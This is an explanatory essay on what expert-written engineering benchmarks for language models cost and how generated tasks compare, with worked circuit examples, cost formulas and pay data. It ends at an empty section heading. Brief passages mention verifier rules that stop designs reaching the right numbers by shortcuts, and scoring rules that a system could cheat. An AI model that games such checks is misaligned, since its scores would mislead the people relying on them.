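# The cost of expert-written engineering benchmarks for language models, and synthetic tasks as an alternative

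## What an engineering benchmark consists of and what makes it valid

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model on every problem and use the resulting score to compare models and to make claims about what a model can do. Engineering benchmarks take their problems from work such as analysing a circuit, writing the code that describes a digital chip, or designing a controller for a motor. Each problem, called an item, consists of a question and whatever a grader needs to score a reply.

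### One item from start to finish

The voltage divider is one of the first circuits electronics students learn. A source holds one point of the circuit at 1 volt above ground. Current flows from that point through a 1,000-ohm resistor, R1, to a junction, then through a 2,000-ohm resistor, R2, to ground. The model must find the voltage at the junction.

An item can present this circuit as a schematic, a drawing of the components and the connections between them. For the divider it is a simple loop, with the source on one side, the two resistors stacked on the other, and the label "out" where the resistors meet. An item can also present the circuit as a netlist, a text list of the components and the nodes (connection points) that each one joins:

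```
Two-resistor divider
V1 in 0 1
R1 in out 1k
R2 out 0 2k
.end
```

The top line is a title, the last line marks the end of the list, and node 0 is ground. Each of the three middle lines gives a component's name, its two nodes and its value, so the line for R1 puts 1,000 ohms between the nodes "in" and "out". The drawing and the list describe the same circuit, but models don't read them equally well. In early trials for *CIRCUIT*, a set of 510 circuit questions from MIT and the chip maker Analog Devices, Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models misread the direction and orientation of components in diagrams, so they added netlists to most of the questions.

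The reference answer is the answer stored with the item and treated as correct in scoring. An engineer can work this one out by hand. The same current flows through R1 and R2, so (1 − V)/1,000 = V/2,000, which gives V = 2/3, or about 0.667 volts. A circuit simulator, which an engineer would need for a circuit with thirty transistors, gets the same number by turning the netlist into equations of this kind and solving them. The best-known simulator is SPICE, which came out of Berkeley in 1973, and ngspice is a free descendant of it. ngspice's *Tutorial* shows beginners how to load a divider file, run one analysis and print the voltage at the node "out".

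The last component is the scoring rule. Skelic and colleagues told models to end with a single number to six decimal places. A program extracted the number and accepted it if it was within 0.001 of the reference answer. For the divider, this rule accepts 0.666667 but rejects 0.67, which most engineers would accept.

Automatic grading can also pass answers that it should fail. When people reread replies from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about 5% of the automatic verdicts were passes that a human reader rejected because the number was right but something in the working was wrong. For example, if both resistors were 1,000 ohms, a model that confused R1 with R2 would still give the correct answer of 0.5 volts. Skelic and colleagues guarded against such luck by posing each problem with five sets of values. GPT-4o answered 48% of the individual questions correctly but got all five versions right for only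 27% of the problems.

### When many answers are correct

A design task might ask for an amplifier with at least a certain gain and at most a certain power consumption, so there is no single correct number to compare an answer with. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks across nine engineering fields, built around the lack of a unique "golden design". One task calls for an amplifier on a 1.4-volt supply with a gain of at least 60 decibels (a factor of 1,000), useful amplification up to 50 megahertz, and a phase margin (a safety margin against oscillation) above 60 degrees. The designer chooses how to connect the transistors and how wide and long to make each one, and many combinations can meet these requirements.

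Each EngDesign task therefore has four parts: a task description, a reference design, a rubric and evaluation scripts. The reference design proves that the requirements can be met and is not used for comparison with the model's answer. The rubric lists criteria whose points add up to 100, so a partly successful design earns partial credit. The scripts simulate the submitted design and apply the rubric to the results.

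In one task from *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), a grader who checked for resemblance to the original circuit would have marked the better answer wrong. In each of the benchmark's 54 tasks, the model receives a working circuit for one chip-manufacturing process and must produce a version for another, often at a lower supply voltage, that meets a table of limits. The original circuit in this task stacks five transistors between the supply rails, and the new supply of 1.2 volts is too low for all five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 resized the stack and did not meet all the limits. Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the stack with a two-stage amplifier of a different type and met every limit.

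Rajabi and colleagues score designs with a verifier, a program that checks each one against fixed rules or a simulation. It returns "pass" if the circuit meets every limit, "fail" if it works but misses one, "does not work" if it doesn't function, and "invalid" if the netlist is missing, the design breaks a rule or the simulation produces an error. The rules prevent circuits from reaching the right numbers by a shortcut. For example, one forbids any component that joins the input directly to the output. Four of the tasks are deliberately impossible. One requires two currents to stay equal over 1.06 volts of output range, but the physical limit is 1.05, so the correct reply is that the task is infeasible.

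Building the verifier also takes circuit knowledge. *SAFTAC* (2026), a paper on training open models for analog design, describes testbenches (the surrounding circuit and the commands that take the measurements) that its researchers designed and validated by hand for each type of circuit. If a high-gain amplifier is simulated without feedback, its output may get stuck at one of its limits, which makes the measured gain worthless. The testbench has to close a feedback loop around the amplifier and calculate the gain from measurements of that loop.

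Matching programs and simulators are poorly suited to grading some answers, such as explanations. Suppose the question is why the divider's output drops to 0.5 volts when somebody connects a 2,000-ohm load across R2. A good answer explains that the load and R2 together act like a single 1,000-ohm resistor, so the two halves of the divider now have equal resistance. A rubric might assign one point to each part of that explanation, but a reader still has to decide whether the answer deserves each point. The reader can be an engineer or an LLM judge, which is a language model used to grade other models' answers.

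A benchmark builder can match answers to a reference, run a verifier, or have a person or model judge answers against a rubric. EngDesign combines the last two by using scripts to award the rubric's points. Matching is the most common method in language-model testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found exact matching in 81% of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, LLM judges in 17% and human ratings in 13%, with some benchmarks using several methods.

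Experts write the problems, produce the reference answers or draw the schematics, and grade the open-ended answers that no program can score. For EngDesign, graduate students and researchers submitted each task with a rubric, scoring code and a working solution. After a first round of review, faculty members in the relevant field reviewed each task again.

### What a score supports

Bean and colleagues define validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, a perfect score on a hundred voltage-divider problems is good evidence that a model can apply Ohm's law to two resistors, but the same score on the same problems is almost no evidence that it can design a power supply.

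Results from serious benchmarks need the same care. Rajabi and colleagues checked their own reference designs at five combinations of fast and slow transistors, because real chips vary in manufacture, but they simulated the models' answers only at the typical combination and 27 °C. A pass supports the claim that the circuit works in simulation under those conditions, but the circuit might still fail when manufactured.

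People who call a benchmark good may have any of five properties in mind, and a test can easily have one without the others.

A valid benchmark needs correct reference answers and correct verdicts based on them, but these are often wrong. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) traces three failures on benchmarks of hardware code, the text from which software builds a digital circuit, to items whose specification and testbench contradict each other. In one, the specification names the module "freq_diveven" but the testbench looks for "freq_divbyeven", so a model that follows the specification fails.

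Errors in the models' favour are harder to spot, because nobody complains about a pass. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) checked for them in RTLLM, a widely used set of 50 chip-design problems, by planting small faults in the reference designs and counting how many the testbenches caught. Of the 46 designs that Bhadra could test this way, 72% had testbenches that missed more than 5% of the faults. Three testbenches caught none. One further reference design failed its own testbench before any faults were planted. In Bhadra's own suite, 14 of the 60 testbenches also missed more than 5% of the faults.

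**Coverage of real work.** A benchmark's items should sample the work that the claim is about. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a dataset includes the full range of relevant situations and whether those situations resemble the ones real users bring. The paper's case is a chatbot for school social workers, but the distinction also applies to engineering. A thousand resistor-divider problems with random values would all have correct answers but would cover only one topic from a first-year textbook. Few benchmarks of any kind include complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues found them in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

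**Difficulty** depends on the test conditions as much as on the items. Rajabi and colleagues set 28 tasks with tightened but achievable limits. Without feedback, no model passed any of the 17 tasks that involve the more complex amplifiers. When models could see the simulation results and make up to three attempts in total, GPT-6.1-sol went from solving 2 of the 28 tasks to solving 13, including at least two of those 17.

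A benchmark should be able to rank models, but pass rates can't do this if every model passes every task or fails every task. EngDesign includes five analog chip design tasks, and none of the twelve models from 2024 and 2025 that Guo and colleagues tested passed any of them. The models' partial-credit scores on these tasks do differ, ranging from 7 to 31 out of 100, but they place GPT-4o (26) above o3 (20), while o3 passed more than twice as many tasks as GPT-4o across the whole benchmark. Five tasks are too few to settle which ranking to trust.

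A ranking of models can also depend on a setting unrelated to engineering. Bhadra first ran seven models with a cap of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on each reply, and three of them sometimes reached the cap before producing any usable code. With the cap at 16,384, one model rose from fifth place to first, solving 43 tasks instead of 28. The second run came eight days later and used a revised program for reading the replies, so the higher cap probably explains much of that change, but perhaps not all of it.

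A valid benchmark is free from contamination, which is the presence of its items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A model trained on the items may score well from memory rather than skill. Contamination is difficult for outsiders to measure because developers seldom publish their training data. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied two indirect methods to RTLLM and VerilogEval, both sets of hardware-coding problems. One method samples many answers to the same problem and looks for suspicious repetition among them. The other checks whether the model assigns relatively high probabilities even to the words it rates least likely in a text.

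Both methods flagged nearly every problem for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but they disagreed on other models. On RTLLM, the estimate for LLaMA 2 was 24% by repetition and 84% by word probability. Despite being flagged on nearly every problem, GPT-4o solved only 44% of RTLLM and 60% of VerilogEval. Either the methods overcount, or models are often exposed to a problem without learning its answer. Both are probably true, since a standard circuit such as an adder has a conventional solution that a model could repeat without having seen the test.

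Protecting a benchmark against contamination can make its answers harder to check. The chip company NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions to its hardware benchmark CVDP to keep them out of training data. Bhadra's audit requires planting faults in a reference design, so outsiders cannot run it on CVDP's public release. Contamination remains a risk for items adapted from published material. Skelic and colleagues took most of their problems from textbooks and university courses and changed the numbers, which prevents a model from reciting a memorised answer but not from applying a memorised method.

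Expert time is expensive at every stage of a benchmark that needs it, and builders have responded in three ways. Some still pay engineers to write the problems, solve them and grade the replies. Others use Self-Instruct, in which a language model generates new tasks from a small human-written set and the builders filter the results. A third group writes templates, which are problems with variable quantities, and uses programs to fill in the values, compute the answers and verify the designs.

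## What expert problems, schematics and grading cost

Some of the expert work on a benchmark is done once, before release, when engineers write the items and review one another's work. The rest recurs after release, because somebody has to grade every new model's answers, fix the errors that users find, and eventually replace items that every model can solve.

Building the benchmark costs

```
N × (w + a + r) × p
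```

where N is the number of items and p is the hourly pay. The other three letters are hours per item: w for writing the question, a for preparing the answer and schematic, and r for independent review. Each round of testing then costs

```
N × M × (g × p + c)
```

where M is the number of models in the round, g is the time an expert needs to grade one answer, in hours, and c is the computing cost of producing that answer. Upkeep comes on top.

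If each item takes four hours to write, including the question, answer and schematic, and two hours to review, a 200-item benchmark would take 1,200 hours to build. At $100 an hour, that is $120,000, or $600 an item. Testing ten models would produce 2,000 answers. If an expert grades each one in 15 minutes, grading would take 500 hours and add $50,000 per round, before any computing costs. After three rounds, grading would have cost $150,000, more than building the benchmark.

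A verifier brings g close to zero but raises a, because an engineer has to build and check the testbench first.

### Documented pay and hours

The fullest public account of such a budget is for GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein, who led the project, wrote in a 2024 post for NYU's Alignment Research Group that the project cost about $120,000, not counting his own salary, and that experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. He estimated that each question took half an hour of writing, two 15-minute checks by other experts, and three 20-minute attempts by people from outside the field. That comes to two hours, or about $200.

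The total matches the assumed budget above only by coincidence. GPQA's money would cover about 600 questions at two hours each, while the assumed budget covers 200 items at six hours each. Checking takes three quarters of the time in Rein's breakdown but only a third in the assumed budget.

Some of the questions a project pays for are unusable. Experts checking GPQA's full set agreed with the question writer about 74% of the time, after Rein and his colleagues excluded cases where the checker had clearly made a mistake. If the other 26% were discarded, each remaining question would have cost about $270. Rein adds that spending more expert time on each question could easily raise the total cost to high six or even seven figures. He says money is only part of the difficulty, since most people with deep expertise already have good jobs.

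*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having an expert answer one GPQA question costs $58. The estimate multiplies GPQA's rate of $100 an hour by 35 minutes, roughly how long the non-experts took.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, offered question writers prizes instead of hourly pay. Scale Labs, part of the data company that organised it with the Center for AI Safety, describes a pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. The pool averages $200 per question, the same as for GPQA, but half of it went to 50 questions, and at least 1,950 of the 2,500 earned no prize, only the chance of co-authorship.

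The $500,000 pool also leaves out the reviewers' work, so it is a minimum figure for the cost. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried every submission on leading models and rejected those that the models could answer. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the rest, and organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

A few benchmarks in other fields report expert work in more detail. *ORCA* (2026) tests the translation of data-science code, *LexPilot* (2026) covers legal advice in Chinese civil cases, and *MRMR* (2025) tests document retrieval across academic subjects. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) describes a test built from Korean professional exams, and *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) describes a long-running evaluation across many disciplines.

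| Source | Work | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ORCA* | Translating code and checking the result | 35 minutes for a small task, 2.5 hours for a whole project; about 1,400 hours in all | $24 an hour |
| *LexPilot* | Reviewing 800 short consultations | 15 hours for each of two experts | $15 an hour |
| *MRMR* | Labelling and checking questions | 14 minutes a question | $7 an hour, before a quality adjustment |
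| *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* | Turning exam PDFs into structured text | 23 people over 8 working days | $8.83 an hour on average, about $14,000 in all |
| *LLMEval-Fair* | Annotating and cleaning questions | 38 experts, each over 30 to 60 days | $48,700 in all |

The rates range from $7 to $100 an hour, and the work also varies widely. The legal experts spent little more than a minute on each consultation because they only had to decide whether it left out necessary information. At *ORCA*'s rate, the 1,200 hours in the assumed budget would cost $28,800 instead of $120,000, so the choice of hourly rate alone can change the estimate about fourfold.

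Engineering papers give very little information about either number. The ethics statement of *EEE-Bench*, a set of 2,860 problems in electrical and electronics engineering, promises "fair compensation" to annotators and graduate students but gives no amount. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed benchmarks for robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. It found that most papers report no comparable budgets or person-hours, so it compared costs only in words.

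### Schematics

Published figures for the time spent drawing and correcting schematics are even harder to find. *SINA* (2026), which presents a program for turning images of schematics into netlists, describes the usual manual transcription as slow and error-prone but does not report how many hours it takes. One source of error is that two wires can cross on the page without being electrically connected, and often the only sign of this is a missing dot.

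*AMSnet-q* (2026) explains that programs for recognizing schematics recover a circuit's geometry but cannot tell which connection is the input, which is the supply and which sets a transistor's operating point. An engineer has to inspect the netlist and label these connections before a simulator can test the circuit. The paper therefore concludes that such programs don't greatly reduce the human effort needed to get each circuit ready for a testbench.

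An experiment in *SPARC* (2026) gives some idea of how much the correction matters. SPARC answers questions about circuits by writing and running simulations. Its developers took 1,205 circuit questions from EEE-Bench, had GPT-5 draft a netlist for each diagram, and corrected the drafts by hand. The system answered 83.1% of the questions with the corrected netlists and 65.3% with uncorrected netlists that a model had extracted. On a second set of questions the drop was larger, from 81.4% to 50.7%. If a builder computed reference answers from uncorrected netlists, errors of this kind would end up in the answer key.

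Models are getting better at the first draft. In the same paper, the F1 score for identifying components, which falls when components are missed or invented, rose from 47.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 54.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Drafts still need a great deal of correction, though probably less with newer models.

The closest measurement of correction time comes from chemistry. In *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025), four annotators processed the same graphics both from scratch and by correcting a program's output. Correction saved 0.397 hours per graphic, or about 24 minutes. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that saving is worth about $12, against 11 cents in model charges. If correction saved as much time on circuit schematics, the 200-item benchmark would save about $7,900 of its $120,000. Nobody seems to have timed this for circuits, and the saving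 could be much larger for a thirty-transistor amplifier than for a voltage divider.

Benchmark builders can avoid redrawing a circuit when they have the original design file. *PCBnet* (2026) starts from more than 300 circuit-board designs in KiCad and EasyEDA formats. Software produces both the picture and the netlist from the same file, so the two match. People still had to correct the labels that mark components and text in the images. The method also requires a published design file, which textbook circuits seldom have.

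### Running, grading and upkeep

For a question-and-answer test, the computing cost c is usually small. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) spent about $174 running two commercial models on *Enginuity*, their benchmark of engineering diagrams, plus about 16 hours on a graphics processor for two open models. They also estimated the electricity use and carbon emissions, but not the hours their expert spent writing questions.

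Evaluating agents costs far more, because each task takes many steps and the model rereads its growing record at every step. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, and that testing a single agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Agents' results also vary from run to run, and running the leaderboard's tests eight times to account for this would cost about $320,000.

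Expert grading would cost much more than these sums. The leaderboard's attempts cost less than $2 each on average, while paying an engineer $100 an hour to spend 15 minutes reading one costs $25. At that rate, having engineers read all 21,730 attempts would have cost about $543,000.

An LLM judge costs less than an expert grader but can still be expensive. On PaperBench, the small model o3-mini grades one replicated paper for $66, or all 20 for $1,320. The larger o1 costs about $830 a paper, roughly twice what the agent spends on model calls. Builders who use a judge also need an expert to check it. Kumar and colleagues had 478 answers to open questions, and an expert scored 15 of them. At the assumed 15 minutes each, having an expert grade all 478 would have cost about $12,000.

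Maintaining a benchmark starts with correcting its errors. Phan and colleagues opened their questions to public review after release, and their paper lists a separate group of auditors as well as contributors to a rolling version. To help direct such reviews, the Stanford AI Lab developed a statistical method that flags questions with odd patterns of right and wrong answers across models. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked as most suspicious were flawed, so experts spent less time checking sound ones.

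Replacing benchmarks is the larger expense. On a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, the host, Anson, said most benchmarks last only months before models solve nearly everything in them, very good ones last a year or two, and builders now spend millions of dollars on them. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, replied that GPQA lasted about two years and was worth its price. GPQA cost $120,000, or $60,000 for each year it lasted. If the assumed 200-item benchmark also lasted two years, and ten new models were graded every six months, it would cost $120,000 to build and $200,000 to grade.

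Burnham also argued that a benchmark that models solve on release is still informative, because it puts a number on a vague impression of progress. That is a fair defence of the spending, but it doesn't make the next benchmark cheaper. His colleague Tom Adamczewski expects costs to keep rising as models take on more impressive tasks, and thinks the value of knowing what they can do may rise just as fast.

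### What a small budget does to a score

A fixed budget limits the number of items, and the number of items limits the precision of the score. If a model answers a share q of N items correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

```
1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) / N)
```

In repeated draws of N items from the same large pool, about 95% of the scores would fall within this margin of the model's true accuracy on the pool. The margin is widest at 50% accuracy. The costs below use the assumed $600 to build an item and $25 to grade an answer.

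| Items | 95% margin at 50% accuracy | Cost to build | Cost to grade ten models once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 points either way | $36,000 | $15,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| 300 | 6 points | $180,000 | $75,000 |
| 5,343 | 1.3 points | $3.2 million | $1.3 million |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so precision becomes expensive quickly when people write every item.

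A small test can reverse the ranking of two models. MMMU, a general test of college-level problems with images, has only 30 electronics problems in the part with public answers, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The supplement to *EEE-Bench* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56.7% on these 30 and GPT-4o 53.3%, a lead of one problem. On EEE-Bench's 2,860 problems, GPT-4o led by 46.8% to 42.0%. The two tests cover different topics, so the reversal might reflect a real difference in skills, but a one-problem lead is no evidence of that.

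One part of Enginuity is smaller than the other because an expert had to write its questions. Kumar and colleagues worked from ten US military repair manuals, in which every assembly diagram comes with a printed table of its parts. A program matched diagrams to tables, and a model copied the tables into a usable format. People checked 50 of these copies and found 819 of 830 entries correct. The process produced 2,056 labelled diagrams, and the researchers used 494 of them to test whether models can list the parts. Questions that require an understanding of the diagram, such as which hardware a mechanic must replace during an assembly job, had no printed answers, so a domain expert wrote 60 of them, five for each of 12 diagrams.

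The benchmark's 494 figures were enough to separate some of the models. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.179 for matching the wording of the part descriptions, Qwen3-VL scored 0.090 and Gemma 4 scored 0.058, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On the 60 questions, an LLM judge gave the four models average marks between 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5, each with an interval about 0.8 to 1.0 wide. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ranking the models by these marks is not statistically reliable and call the question set a diagnostic probe.

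Those intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues calculated them by resampling single questions, as if all 60 were independent, but a model that misreads a diagram may fail all five questions about it. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per diagram and ρ measures how alike the results within a diagram are. If ρ were 0.2, an assumed value, the 60 questions would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the margin of error for a score of 50% would grow from 13 points to 17. Five questions on each of 60 diagrams would estimate a model's score more precisely than 25 questions on each of 12, and would take about as long to write.

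Comparing two models on the same items removes some of the noise, since only the items on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 60 questions. One of them must answer at least 15 of those 20 correctly for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, which is a lead of 10 questions, or 17 percentage points. Running each model eight times would average out its own inconsistency, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 60 questions.

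Shrinking a test can reduce the cost of running it with little loss of precision, but it doesn't reduce the cost of writing it. Hugging Face describes tinyBenchmarks, which estimates scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, from 100 of them with an error of about 2%. A random 100 would have a margin of about 10 points. The chosen 100 do better because they are selected using earlier models' results on the full test, so somebody must already have written that test and run many models on it. Agent benchmarks can be shrunk by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best, compared with 100 to 200 for some question-and-answer tests.

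### Where automation moves the cost

Generated tasks are attractive mainly because they allow larger tests at a lower price per item. Lai and colleagues examined what happens to the other costs and describe the result as "cost transfer rather than cost elimination". For the stage in which builders define the tasks, they describe the changes roughly as follows.

| How builders produce tasks | Cost saved | Cost added | What then limits quality |
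|---|---|---|---|
| Experts by hand | Building tools and validators | Expert design, reaching agreement, slow growth in coverage | Gaps in coverage, designers' biases |
| Scripts and templates | Writing similar tasks over and over | Writing and maintaining templates | Template bias, ambiguous tasks |
| Models propose, people accept | Finding ideas and varying the language | Validating tasks, safety review, recording prompts and model versions | Tasks that look plausible but are invalid |
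| Agents generate, test and revise | Refreshing tasks and revising them after failures | Audit logs, rules for undoing changes, independent acceptance tests | Comparing scores when the tasks keep changing |

They find the same shift at later stages. A model that labels data saves annotators' time, but people then have to check for fabricated labels. A model can also draft a scoring rule quickly, but an expert still has to check whether the rule measures the intended skill and whether a system could cheat it. When agents keep changing a benchmark, governance adds more work, because somebody must keep old versions, protect hidden tests and answer for each change.

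These entries are judgments about where costs arise, not measurements, and the survey does not show that the added costs are as large as the savings. In the chemistry study, annotators saved 24 minutes per graphic even though they reviewed every output, which suggests that the added costs can be much smaller. In the formula, automation lowers w and tends to raise r. If a model wrote all 200 items for free and engineers still reviewed each for two hours, the build would cost $40,000 instead of $120,000.

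Reducing the cost much further means that experts can't read every item. *EternalMath* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated mathematics problems from 891 templates based on recent research papers and had experts audit a random sample of 100. The experts solved each problem from scratch and compared their answers with the program's, and 98 passed. An audit of 100 problems costs the same however large the full set is, but it only estimates how many of the other problems are wrong and doesn't identify which ones.

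## The case for keeping experts as authors

Benchmark builders who keep paying for expert work believe that engineers contribute unpublished designs, a sense of which requirements matter in practice, and problems that current models can't solve, all of which cheaper sources lack. Heiner argued in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a benchmark for progress beyond current models needs knowledge from outside those models. On this view, relying heavily on AI-written tasks risks reproducing the models' existing limits.

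### DesignQA

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can check a design against written requirements. The requirements come from the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which student teams design, build and race a car. MIT's team supplied test data and computer-aided design (CAD) models of its car, material that engineering companies rarely release.

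A typical question shows an engineering drawing and asks whether the design complies with a numbered rule. For each of 20 rules about dimensions, the benchmark's builders made three drawings. One showed a compliant design with its dimensions labeled, one showed a violation, and one showed a compliant design with only a scale bar. The real car complied with the rules, so they had to create the violations by editing a dimension or the CAD model. They then repeated all 60 questions with the relevant parts highlighted in pink.

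The question writers came from the racing team, the software company Autodesk, and academic research. The two groups that had not written a question reviewed it. Doris and colleagues rejected crowdsourced and synthetic questions because, in highly technical fields, they are easier to produce but often worse. They state this as a general observation, but some data support it. *BenchMarker* (2026), which checks multiple-choice questions against 19 writing rules, found fewer flaws in questions from educators' exams than in those written automatically or by crowdworkers.

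Most of DesignQA, however, came from a script.

| Part | Questions | How the builders made them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1,192 | A script split the rulebook into numbered rules and asked for the exact text of each |
| Compilation | 30 | People chose 30 terms, and a search found the rules that mention them |
| Definition | 31 | People highlighted a component in the CAD model for the tested model to name |
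| Presence | 62 | People made two close-ups for each of those components, one with it and one without |
| Dimension | 120 | People drew the compliant and non-compliant designs described above |
| Functional performance | 16 | People wrote varied questions about test results, materials and simulations |

The retrieval questions make up 82% of the benchmark. Someone had to decide which sections of the rulebook concern the car's design, but no engineer had to write or answer these questions. People made 229 questions by hand, 16% of the benchmark. The double review did not cover questions derived from other questions, such as the 60 with pink highlights, so it reached at most 169 of the 229.

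The search used to produce answers to the compilation questions counts a rule as relevant if it contains the term, falls under a rule that does, or is mentioned in either. GPT-4o lost points for omitting rules linked to "aerodynamic" only by such a mention, although the question didn't say to include them and an engineer might have omitted them too.

The correct answer is "yes" for 80 of the 120 dimension questions, because every scale-bar drawing is compliant. A model that always answered "yes" would score 67%, higher than five of the seven set-ups that Doris and colleagues tested. They compared the models with a coin flip, which scores 50%. Experts reviewing each question separately would not catch this, since every question can be correct while the set is unbalanced.

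Doris and colleagues concede that the cost of expert writing and validation limited them to one rulebook and kept some parts of the benchmark small. The functional performance part has only 16 questions because suitable vehicle test data was hard to find. GPT-4o answered 15 of them correctly when given the whole rulebook, and one more mistake would have lowered its score by about 6 points.

### Writing tasks and editing them

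EngDesign gives experts a larger role. Its 101 tasks contain 473 separately graded requirements, nearly five per task. For a controller that regulates the temperature of a stirred tank, an engineer has to decide what makes a design acceptable, including how fast the temperature must settle, how far it may overshoot and how much margin must remain before the system becomes unstable. The engineer then has to write code that measures each of these.

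Guo and colleagues also used the model o4-mini to screen submissions for missing information before people reviewed them. Reviewers could accept a task, send it back for revision or reject it as infeasible, trivial or unrelated to design. The best of the twelve models, o3, passed 34% of the tasks on average. One drawback of the expert-built checks is that 34 tasks need licensed software such as MATLAB or Cadence. A tester without the licences can run only the other 67, which include none of the five analog chip tasks.

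*PCB-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used experts as both authors and reviewers. The benchmark covers where to place components on a printed circuit board and how to route the copper traces between them. It has about 3,700 text questions, about 500 questions with images, and 174 complete board projects from an open-source platform. Experts designed a syllabus and drew the content from textbooks, web pages, training courses, other experts and the output of commercial models. Two specialists, a senior professor and a PhD-level researcher, wrote or reviewed every question and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not calculate an agreement rate, so how often they initially disagreed is unknown.

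Their review didn't catch everything in the paper. The overview figure includes a question about why high-frequency traces should stay away from analog circuits, with the answer "To effectively filter power noise and provide immediate current response." That answer describes what a decoupling capacitor does, so it probably belongs to a different question. The mistake may be only in the figure.

Expert authorship didn't make PCB-Bench's multiple-choice questions hard, either. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, scored between 92% and 99% on the four groups of text questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored between 82% and 94%.

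Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025) used experts mainly as editors in *MMCircuitEval*. They collected 3,614 questions on circuit design from textbooks, question banks and websites, and generated others from 42 product datasheets. They also wrote 98 code snippets by hand and paraphrased some existing questions to enlarge the set. Engineers and PhD students then checked the relevance, correctness, difficulty label and format of each question and its answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, even after several rounds of checking, they can't guarantee that every answer is correct.

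The editors also deleted questions that were too simple and questions they thought existing models couldn't answer. Later models could have shown progress on those harder questions. A large benchmark can therefore have an artificially low ceiling even if experts review all of it.

### The benchmark ceiling argument

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the hardest questions are the ones most worth paying for. Their working paper, dated May 2026 and posted by the talent platform micro1 that July, describes how useful an item is with a formula:

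```
d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)
```

Here d is how well the item separates the best models, θ is its difficulty, and c is the capability of those models. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals capability and decreases as the gap between them grows. The variable z measures, from 0 to 1, how much developers or their models have been exposed to the item, through training data or by tuning a model to the test.

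The argument starts from the well-supported premise that easy items stop separating models as c rises. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies evaluation, calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest possible. PCB-Bench's multiple-choice questions were nearly saturated when published. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimated the difficulty of individual items from models' answers and found that even the hardest items in widely used benchmarks were well below the ability of the best models.

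Esposito and Zhang conclude that the remaining signal lies in the "hard tail" of the test. Their formula supports a slightly different claim, which they also acknowledge, that the signal lies in items close to the models' current limit. Items that every model fails, like EngDesign's analog chip tasks, distinguish between models no better than items that every model solves.

The argument depends on the premise that only rare experts can write items at that limit. Esposito and Zhang say such items need judgment that nobody can reduce to rules, answers that specialists may have to argue over, and an understanding of how models fail. Few people combine all of this with skill at writing tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that ten thousand less expert writers could not replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly write easy and medium questions. If they are right, the cost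 of replacing worn-out items rises faster and faster as models improve.

The mathematics assumes both the link between expertise and difficulty and the steep rise in cost. The evidence for these assumptions is pay data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. Their pay premium over their main jobs was 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest. This suggests that the labour is scarce, but it doesn't show that those workers' questions are harder for models, because the difficulty measure combined a rating, the time taken and the variation in quality scores. Esposito and Zhang themselves say it is an open question how an expert's credentials relate to the difficulty of the resulting items.

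Esposito and Zhang also have an interest in the answer. micro1 recruits and supplies experts for this kind of work, and its page for their paper identifies Esposito as the company's chief economist. Evidence from a company that doesn't sell expert labour would carry more weight, though this interest is no reason to dismiss the argument.

Other evidence is mixed on whether generated tasks are easier than expert-written ones. Some comparisons have found that they are, as Esposito and Zhang would expect. But AnalogPortBench includes tasks that no model passed at the first attempt, and these were made by tightening the limits on circuits already in hand. Experts had built the circuits and the verifier, but much of the extra difficulty then came from changing numbers. Rare expertise may therefore be needed to create each new kind of task, but not to write each item.

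### Errors in expert-written tests

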